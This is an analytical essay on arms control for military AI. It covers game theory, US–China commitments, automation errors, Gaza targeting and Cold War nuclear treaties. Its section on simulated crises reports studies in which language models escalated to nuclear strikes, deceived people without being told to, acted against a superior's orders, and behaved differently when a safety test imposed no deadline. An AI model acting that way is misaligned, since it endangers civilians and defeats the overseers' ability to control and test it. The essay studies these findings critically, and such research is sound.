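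He was wrong about China's civilian rules, because Beijing has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. But the worry does not depend on that. In a democracy, courts, legislators and journalists help to enforce a promise, while a closed state can sign the same text and carry on in secret. Cheating on an AI agreement is also hard to detect. Inspections could help, but an inspector may learn about weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, a risk that Fujimoto and Benz list among the common criticisms of arms control.

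The argument has a simple structure in game theory. Suppose two states each rank four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although each could have had 3 if both had held back. Dasdan argues that AI development plausibly has this structure but does not claim to establish it, and cites Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If the winner would probably lose control of what it had built, winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, so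 a state prefers to hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

How much a state loses by keeping a promise that its rival breaks depends on the promise. A state that kept to a limit on attack drones could lose a battle to one that cheated. But a state that kept software out of its nuclear launch decision would lose very little if its rival broke the same promise, and would have no reason to break it too.

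### Colin Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued more generally in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail. In his view, states want limits on weapons because they fear one another, but the same fear makes them refuse any limit that would really constrain them. They can reach a serious agreement only once relations have improved so much that they no longer need one.

Fujimoto and Benz mention two related criticisms of arms control. Schofield argued in 2000 that a successful agreement can make war more likely, because it may weaken the balance of power that was restraining both sides. Codevilla argued in 2015 that arms control is futile because it cannot change the conflicting interests that make states arm.

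The war in Ukraine seems to support Gray's view. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons for years, yet Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and one forecast for 2025 was above 4.5 million. By one account that Dasdan cites, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the signal or the target is out of range. These failures give both armies a strong reason to let drones finish attacks by themselves, and by late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could do so once locked on to a target. Still, Russia and Ukraine had no agreement limiting drones, so, as Dasdan points out, the war doesn't show whether one would have held.

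Gray's paradox is a much stronger argument against limits on weapons that armies badly want than against measures to prevent accidents. Fujimoto and Benz draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that enemies can both gain from avoiding a war that neither wants. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they trusted each other very little. The paradox is also hard to disprove, since a sceptic can always say that a successful treaty must have been unimportant.

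### Precision, defence and the cost of delay

A US working paper to the CCW in 2018 argued that autonomy in weapons could spare civilians, for example by guiding munitions more accurately or disarming those that miss. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has gone further and suggested that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot can wait to be shot at before it fires, and it does not take revenge for a dead friend. If Arkin is right, a ban would cause avoidable deaths for as long as it lasted.

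The argument also applies to a state's own people. Computers can track incoming missiles faster than a crew can, and Ukraine's defence ministry lists reducing risk to its personnel as one aim of drones that can complete missions without a link to their operator, according to Dasdan. A rule that kept such systems out of service would most disadvantage the side under attack.

Even if AI makes strikes more accurate, it may not reduce civilian deaths. If AI halves the number of civilians killed per strike and an army then carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that US forces, which used AI to analyse potential targets, struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. The figure does not show how many civilians died or how many strikes there would have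 been without AI.

Arkin himself has preferred a moratorium to a ban, to last until robots can meet the standard he hopes for, and a moratorium is a form of special restraint. The two-part treaty that most campaigners want would also allow ship defences and drones that hunt radars at sea. The humanitarian argument is therefore a good reason not to ban all autonomy, and anyone who makes it ought to welcome a commitment to test whether a weapon is as precise as its makers promise.

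### Leaders who want to keep control

AI Frontiers published its commentary partly in response to a study in which chatbots resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The commentary argues that such experiments have little to do with how governments behave. It cites the lack of training data and the risk of enemy interference, but its main point is that politicians do not reach high office by doubting their own judgement, and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives to AI. This applies even more to authoritarian leaders. In China the power to launch belongs to Xi Jinping as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

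Armed forces have little need for such a system. AI helps them find moving targets, such as a truck that changed position ten minutes ago, but most nuclear targets are large and planners have usually chosen them in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. It concludes that Biden and Xi could easily promise human control because neither would have considered anything else.

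History makes the psychological claim less certain. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, because he might be dead or out of reach. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system designed to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if an attack had destroyed the leadership. These cases show that leaders will share the decision when they fear they won't survive to make it, although both arrangements gave it to people and so don't show that a leader would trust a machine. Published procurement requests are also a poor guide to a country's most secret programmes.

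The argument is much weaker outside nuclear launch. A commander whose drone is jammed has every reason to delegate decisions to AI, and no president's pride prevents it. Even for nuclear weapons, the AI Frontiers commentary expects AI to make war more likely by fuelling an arms race, misleading leaders and leaving them less time. It estimates that leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and respond, and that hypersonic missiles with AI-enabled guidance cut this to less than ten. It therefore argues for a different kind of arms control, which would regulate those missiles instead of collecting more pledges.

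### What the United States opposes and what it accepts

The US government is the most powerful opponent of international rules on AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents this rejection as part of pursuing "real AI sovereignty", or each country's control of its own AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios offered partner countries American technology as the alternative to "imposing global standards". He was speaking about AI in general and promoting American exports, but US diplomats had similarly objected to "centralized control" when they voted against the 2025 UN resolution on military AI.

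Trump's position has softened a little. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). By 9 November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", though Reuters noted that it was unclear how strong these could be. Ten days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

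The Trump administration has made several commitments with China. In May the two countries agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry (The Star, *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

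Bessent described that agreement in two ways, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a much weaker commitment. Under the second version, a general could order an offensive and let autonomous weapons choose every target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

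American military plans fit the smaller promise better. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct US forces (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

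| Kind of commitment | US position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global governance of AI | Rejects it |
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Opposed a mandate to negotiate one in November 2026 |
| Non-binding texts from large meetings | Voted against the 2025 UN resolution and did not endorse the 2026 REAIM declaration |
| Agreements with China | Accepts an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions |
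| Its own nuclear policy | Promises to keep a human in the loop |

Washington has turned down non-binding texts as well as a treaty, so legal force alone does not explain this pattern. Washington seems to accept promises it can interpret for itself and to resist those whose meaning a large group of other states would help decide. Russia similarly affirms human control of its own nuclear weapons but keeps the phrase out of joint documents. A procedure that Washington and Beijing work out privately therefore has a better chance than a declaration open to everyone, even if the declaration asks for less.

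## How dangerous unrestrained military AI is

Mutual restraint makes sense only if one state's military AI endangers its rivals as well as itself, because otherwise the rivals could leave that state to learn from its mistakes. Fujimoto and Benz think the danger is shared, and conclude that each state should want its enemy's weapons to stay under human control, even if it does not trust the people controlling them.

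People could act on a machine's error, as they already have in battle. Automated systems could escalate a clash before anyone intervenes, though the case for this rests largely on simulations. A state could also come to fear that AI has exposed its nuclear forces, but the case for this is mostly theoretical.

### Error and over-trust

An error in a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it. They are more likely to do so if the output is a single score or a mark on a map, with no indication of uncertainty, and if they have no other source to check. Accepting the software's advice is also quicker than overruling it and requires no explanation. Enemies also try to cause errors. Russia and Ukraine both use decoys that copy the visual, radar and heat signatures of real equipment, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Army's academy at West Point.

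Air-defence crews have already killed people by trusting a machine. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Patriot used fixed rules, not machine learning, but its crews were in much the same position as an officer given an AI-generated target list.

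Experimental evidence on whether people rely too much on AI is more mixed. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after seeing advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training might therefore help, though a short course could leave officers with just enough knowledge to over-rely on AI. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers may behave differently.

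In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait and asked them to set rules for using a new AI weapon. Telling some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not made no significant difference to their recommendations. This is worrying if it means experts ignore reliability, but with only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured willingness to use a weapon, which is different from accepting a machine's advice.

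### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He could not launch anything himself, but an American missile would have arrived within about half an hour, so Soviet leaders would have had little time to question a report of an attack.

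Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real first strike, and he knew things that the warning did not take into account. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed nothing, although missiles that far away would still have been below their horizon. But terrible relations with Washington made an attack more plausible, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a malfunction, and later said he had been only about 50 percent sure. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the false alarm.

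A good AI adviser could have compared the satellite's position with the angle of the sun and shown Petrov within seconds that the readings matched a reflection. It could also have reminded him how rare real attacks are. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was one in a million, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in a thousand. Even if the satellites never missed an attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. In a crisis that raised the chance of an attack to one in 10,000, about one alarm in 11 would be real. Nobody knew the true chance in 1983 or knows it now, so any precise probability on the officer's screen would rest on a guess.

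A bad AI adviser could have made things much worse by treating the five reported launches as independent. If it had given each report a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, it would have put the odds against five false reports at a thousand trillion to one and told Petrov that an attack was practically certain. In fact, the same reflection of sunlight caused all five. Engineers can correct for shared causes they have thought of, but the designers of the Soviet system had not prepared it for this one. A model trained on simulated attacks would have the same weakness.

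An AI adviser could also make it harder for officers to disagree. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log that night, and an officer who overruled a highly rated AI could expect worse if he was wrong. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit this kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build them if they cannot. But people don't reliably question warnings either. Petrov thought some colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack.

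### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armies choose targets far more often than they receive nuclear warnings, so recent wars should offer better evidence about how people use machine advice. But armies publish little of this evidence.

There is evidence that military AI has helped Ukraine. Mishra and colleagues describe how Ukrainian forces used MetaConstellation, a Palantir product, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, and credit the software with enabling precise long-range strikes on Russian positions during the recapture of Kherson in 2022. It is hard to judge how much the software contributed, since Ukraine had also recently received accurate American rockets.

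Israel has also used the Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza, but how officers used them is disputed. In April 2024, six intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. If the first two figures are right, the software wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

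The same officers alleged that commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, while the military said it assessed each strike individually. The alleged policy would have killed many civilians no matter how the army chose its targets, but the software would have made it deadlier by supplying targets faster than analysts could.

US forces, using AI to help analyse potential targets, struck about 360 targets a day in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Whether the targets were checked adequately depends on how many people checked them and how long they took. To blame a particular wrong strike on AI, an investigator would need to know what the software recommended, what else the officer saw and whether the officer had a real chance to disagree.

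Hurried approval is therefore a plausible danger to civilians. These wars are weaker evidence of a danger that rival powers share, because most targeting errors harm the people being bombed rather than the army that makes them.

### Escalation faster than people can intervene

Automated systems could start a fight even if each one worked as designed. Suppose a patrol drone loses its radio link and drifts across a border. Twenty seconds later, an automated air-defence battery shoots it down. The drone's companions are already authorised to attack any battery that fires on them, and they destroy this one within three minutes. The duty officer on each side needs ten minutes to find out what happened and wake a minister, and each minister is then told that the other side has attacked.

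Each of these rules is reasonable by itself, but the combination causes trouble, and neither side can test it beforehand because both keep their rules secret. The Modern War Institute notes that researchers were already warning in 1960 that people could lose control of machines by acting too slowly.

Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem with automated selling, and they now halt trading after a steep fall. They can do this because they run the market. Two enemies have no common authority, so each would have to build its own pause and hope that the other did the same. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

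No known war has begun this way. Commanders can largely prevent it by requiring a person to approve any retaliation, though they will resist that requirement where missiles arrive within seconds. Escalation could also happen over days, if staffs on both sides asked language models for options and kept receiving aggressive ones. Several research groups have used simulated crises to test whether models recommend aggressive options.

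### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early and influential experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one language model played all eight fictional nations. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times with each of five models. They scored every action by severity, from −2 for a conciliatory act to 60 for a nuclear one.

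All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare except from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions. Its output once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

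Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model and found that two simple changes made it escalate much less. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can reduce escalation, an aggressive planner's wording could presumably increase it. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their aims.

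*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models in situations where being helpful could conflict with avoiding harm. The study ran 14,400 simulations, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and could launch a nuclear strike against a superior's orders. Stronger reasoning often increased these risks, so more capable models are not necessarily safer.

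Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. AI Frontiers criticised this study, whose 95 percent figure is the share of games in which tactical nuclear weapons were used. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. There were three all-out nuclear attacks, but in two, a random accident built into the game had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the step it chose.

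GPT-5.2 looked peaceful in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons or threatened all-out nuclear attack, and it won 75 percent of those games. A safety test without a deadline would not have revealed this behavior.

Payne's rules favour escalation, however. The side that escalates further on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models an even stronger incentive. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling the model to do all its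 analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 percent.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. It offered the models no reward for winning. In crises, they threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. When a model answered the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases.

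| Study | What a nuclear strike could gain | How often models used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | No outright victory | 0 to 0.2 percent of actions, but about 7 percent for the model without safety training |
| Payne | Territory and possibly victory | In 95 percent of games |
| Touchent | Certain victory without retaliation | In 0 to 100 percent of runs, depending on model, situation and language |
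| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | In under 2 percent of answers about crises |

The units differ, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, nuclear use was common where the rules rewarded it and rare where they did not. Wording affects newer models too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, all escalated more in a dispute over Greenland when prompts primed them for coercion.

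Lamparth and colleagues also gave their Taiwan Strait crisis scenario to three models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on only 10 and GPT-4o on only 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. The two newer models were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices. That is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting an enemy's behavior, since real leaders differ a great deal.

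### From a game to an adviser

In most of these games, the model's choice takes effect immediately. In a real headquarters, its answer goes to an officer who has other sources, standing orders and colleagues. For bad advice to cause a war, the model has to recommend escalation, the officer has to pass that on, a leader has to accept it and the enemy has to respond in kind. The games measure only the first step, under conditions the researchers chose. If models suggested a nuclear threat in 15 percent of crises and leaders accepted one such suggestion in 50, the advice would lead to a threat in 0.3 percent of crises, but the games provide no estimate of how often leaders would accept.

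The games are more useful as a warning about testing. A model that is restrained in one test may be reckless when it faces a deadline or a differently worded prompt, so a defence ministry would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents. Inconsistency is also a problem in an adviser, because an officer who wants an aggressive option can keep asking until one appears and then present it as the computer's recommendation.

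### Fear for nuclear forces

AI could also make war more likely by making states fear for the weapons they count on to strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could locate missile submarines and mobile launchers. It could help to find them by combining more satellite images, sonar and other sensor data than people could search. A government that expected to lose these weapons might fire them early in a crisis, give more officers the power to launch, or build many more warheads. The fear could have these effects even if the rival's AI did not work.

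Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and a rival has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. If the five searches are independent, the chance that at least one submarine escapes is 41 percent, and one can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. If the rival's chance of finding each submarine rises to 99 percent, the chance that at least one escapes falls to 5 percent. Britain and France each normally keep about one submarine on patrol, so a single detection could expose either country's whole force at sea. The attacker would also have to destroy everything it found almost at once.

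The Modern War Institute argues that AI may help the side that hides as much as the side that searches. The hiding side could use AI to insert fake images into a satellite feed or to guide underwater drones that imitate a submarine. Any lead in detection might therefore be brief and hard to measure. This uncertainty could encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but it could also discourage a first strike, because the attacker could not be sure of finding everything. However, the attacker's doubts will reassure the defender only if the defender knows about them.

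A state that fears attack may automate its nuclear response. In 2022 North Korea declared that if an attack endangered its nuclear command, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately", though that could mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine. Payne cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. That credibility would give a weaker state a reason to accept the dangers of error and speed.

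Kimball adds that AI-enabled autonomous weapons could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation. He writes that India launched such an attack on Pakistan in 2025, but gives no evidence. Indian missiles did hit Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. That does not show that the weapons were autonomous or that India was aiming at nuclear infrastructure.

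Rivals have less of a common interest in limiting submarine detection than in preventing false alarms, which benefit nobody. A state that could find enemy submarines would gain a great deal and would be reluctant to give up that ability.

### What would make the danger look larger or smaller

Trials with serving officers would do most to settle how serious over-trust in AI is. Researchers could put many teams through the same simulated crisis, give only some of them an AI adviser, and plant errors in its advice. The danger would look modest if officers caught these errors as often as they caught a colleague's, and much larger if they accepted the advice even when raw sensor data contradicted it, especially if training made no difference.

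Armies that already use AI for targeting could publish how often officers reject its recommendations, how long they take to review each one, and how many approved targets later prove to be wrong. The rejection rate alone would mean little, because it could be near zero either because the software is excellent or because officers aren't really checking it.

Two teams could test how dangerous speed is by separately writing rules for their automated forces, then pitting those forces against each other in an exercise. If small clashes regularly escalated before anyone could stop them, the case for agreed pauses would be strong. Records of real near misses would be better evidence, but states usually keep them secret.

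The hardest question to answer will be whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces. Navies can test it against their own submarines, but they would say the submarines were safe whatever the result. The behaviour of nuclear states may be more informative. If they began to keep more submarines at sea, add warheads or prepare to launch on warning, and cited AI detection as the reason, the fear of detection would already be causing harm.

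## What nuclear agreements achieved

Rivals can share a danger and still fail to agree on any restraint, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. In the 1960s and 1970s they agreed to limit nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons, dangerous behaviour at sea and finally the size of their own forces. They gave up very different things in these agreements, some of which worked much better than others.

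### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and part of its government seriously considered giving them up. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. It would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far behind the others if the system collapsed.

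*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the plan hardened after President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it. Baruch removed the Security Council veto over atomic matters and promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step and let the United States keep its bombs until much later. On 14 June, Baruch told the UN that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators.

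Either sequence left one side exposed. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were its secrecy about its research and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December the UN's atomic commission backed the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

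Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors. Many American officials felt little urgency because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

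This is a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking. But the plan also had a technical flaw that negotiation could not have fixed. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), it relied on uranium being scarce, and by the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for anyone to control the mines. The IAEA, a more modest successor founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own it.

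### The hotline and the partial test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. It did not limit weapons or require inspectors, and neither side lost anything if the other failed to use it. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the United States used it to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet. Nobody knows whether the hotline has prevented a war, but both governments thought it useful enough to upgrade several times.

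In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout had alarmed the public, especially after scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The three governments had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. A test in the atmosphere spreads debris that other countries can collect, so the three governments banned the tests they could detect and still allowed underground ones.

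The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again after signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China refused to join and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty succeeded as a public health measure, but it did little to slow the arms race because the superpowers moved their tests underground. Each superpower carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after signing.

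### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built nuclear weapons after the NPT took effect, and South Africa later dismantled its six. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and joined the treaty as non-nuclear states.

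The superpowers wanted the treaty because every new nuclear state would limit their freedom of action and might drag them into a war. Most other countries had little interest in the bomb themselves but wanted to be sure their neighbours would not get it. The treaty also promised them civilian nuclear technology, and many already had American or Soviet protection.

It is hard to say how much of the result is due to the treaty. Kennedy was describing a fear, and many of the states he had in mind might never have built a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards one in the 1970s and stopped mainly because the United States, which protected them, insisted. The United States could have applied that pressure without a treaty, but the NPT made its demand look less arbitrary and provided inspectors to check compliance.

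Offering civilian nuclear technology risked helping states build weapons. Summerscales notes that France, India and Pakistan all received peaceful nuclear help under the earlier Atoms for Peace programme and later built weapons. Inspections also had gaps. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and the IAEA learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Members then gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites. The treaty held up for decades partly because its members strengthened it after failures.

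### Incidents at Sea, 1972

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Crews on both sides often cut across each other's bows, aimed guns at each other and flew low over each other's decks. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea just after buzzing an American aircraft carrier.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 requires captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks. It sets no limit on either fleet. The two navies report incidents to each other without going through the foreign ministries, and meet every year to discuss them. Both navies accepted the agreement readily because neither gained anything from a collision.

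By the usual estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate clashes. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there. The agreement also leaves out submerged submarines, whose movements neither navy was willing to discuss.

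### From SALT to New START

The superpowers began to limit their own long-range forces only in 1972, when each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so extra missiles added little to either side's security. That year they also restricted missile defences, because a working defence would have given both sides a reason to build more missiles.

| Agreement | Main limit for each side | Result |
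|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles | Both put several warheads on each missile, so warhead numbers kept rising |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | The US Senate never approved it, but both sides largely kept to it until 1986 |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, under the treaty's counting rules | Both met the limits by 2001 |
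| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers | Both met the limits by 2018; it expired in 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see them, but it did not limit warheads, and engineers put more warheads on each launcher. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is now around 12,000. Treaties were only partly responsible for that fall. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

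This partly supports Colin Gray's view that states can agree on serious limits only once they hardly need them. New START, too, dates from a friendly period, but it survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and both countries met its limits in 2018. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that even then the US State Department found no large-scale breach, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. States may need good relations to negotiate a limit, but the limit can last for years after those relations worsen.

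### Deterrence, self-interest and the nuclear taboo

Deterrence is the simplest explanation of why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It also explains why both superpowers eventually accepted limits, since a state that can already retaliate has less need for more warheads. It explains the NPT much less well. The superpowers cooperated on that treaty because both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, even while they backed opposite sides in Vietnam.

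Neither explanation fully accounts for why nuclear powers did not use their nuclear weapons in wars against countries that had none, including wars they lost. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition developed. She studied how American leaders thought about nuclear use against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower's government wanted to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones, but by 1991 officials hardly considered using them against Iraq. In her view, leaders had come to see nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do, whatever its military value.

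Her critics have simpler explanations for some of these cases. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage in Vietnam, where the enemy offered few suitable targets. Leaders could also have worried about provoking China or the Soviet Union, or setting a precedent for others. Public support for the taboo also looks weak. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 percent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

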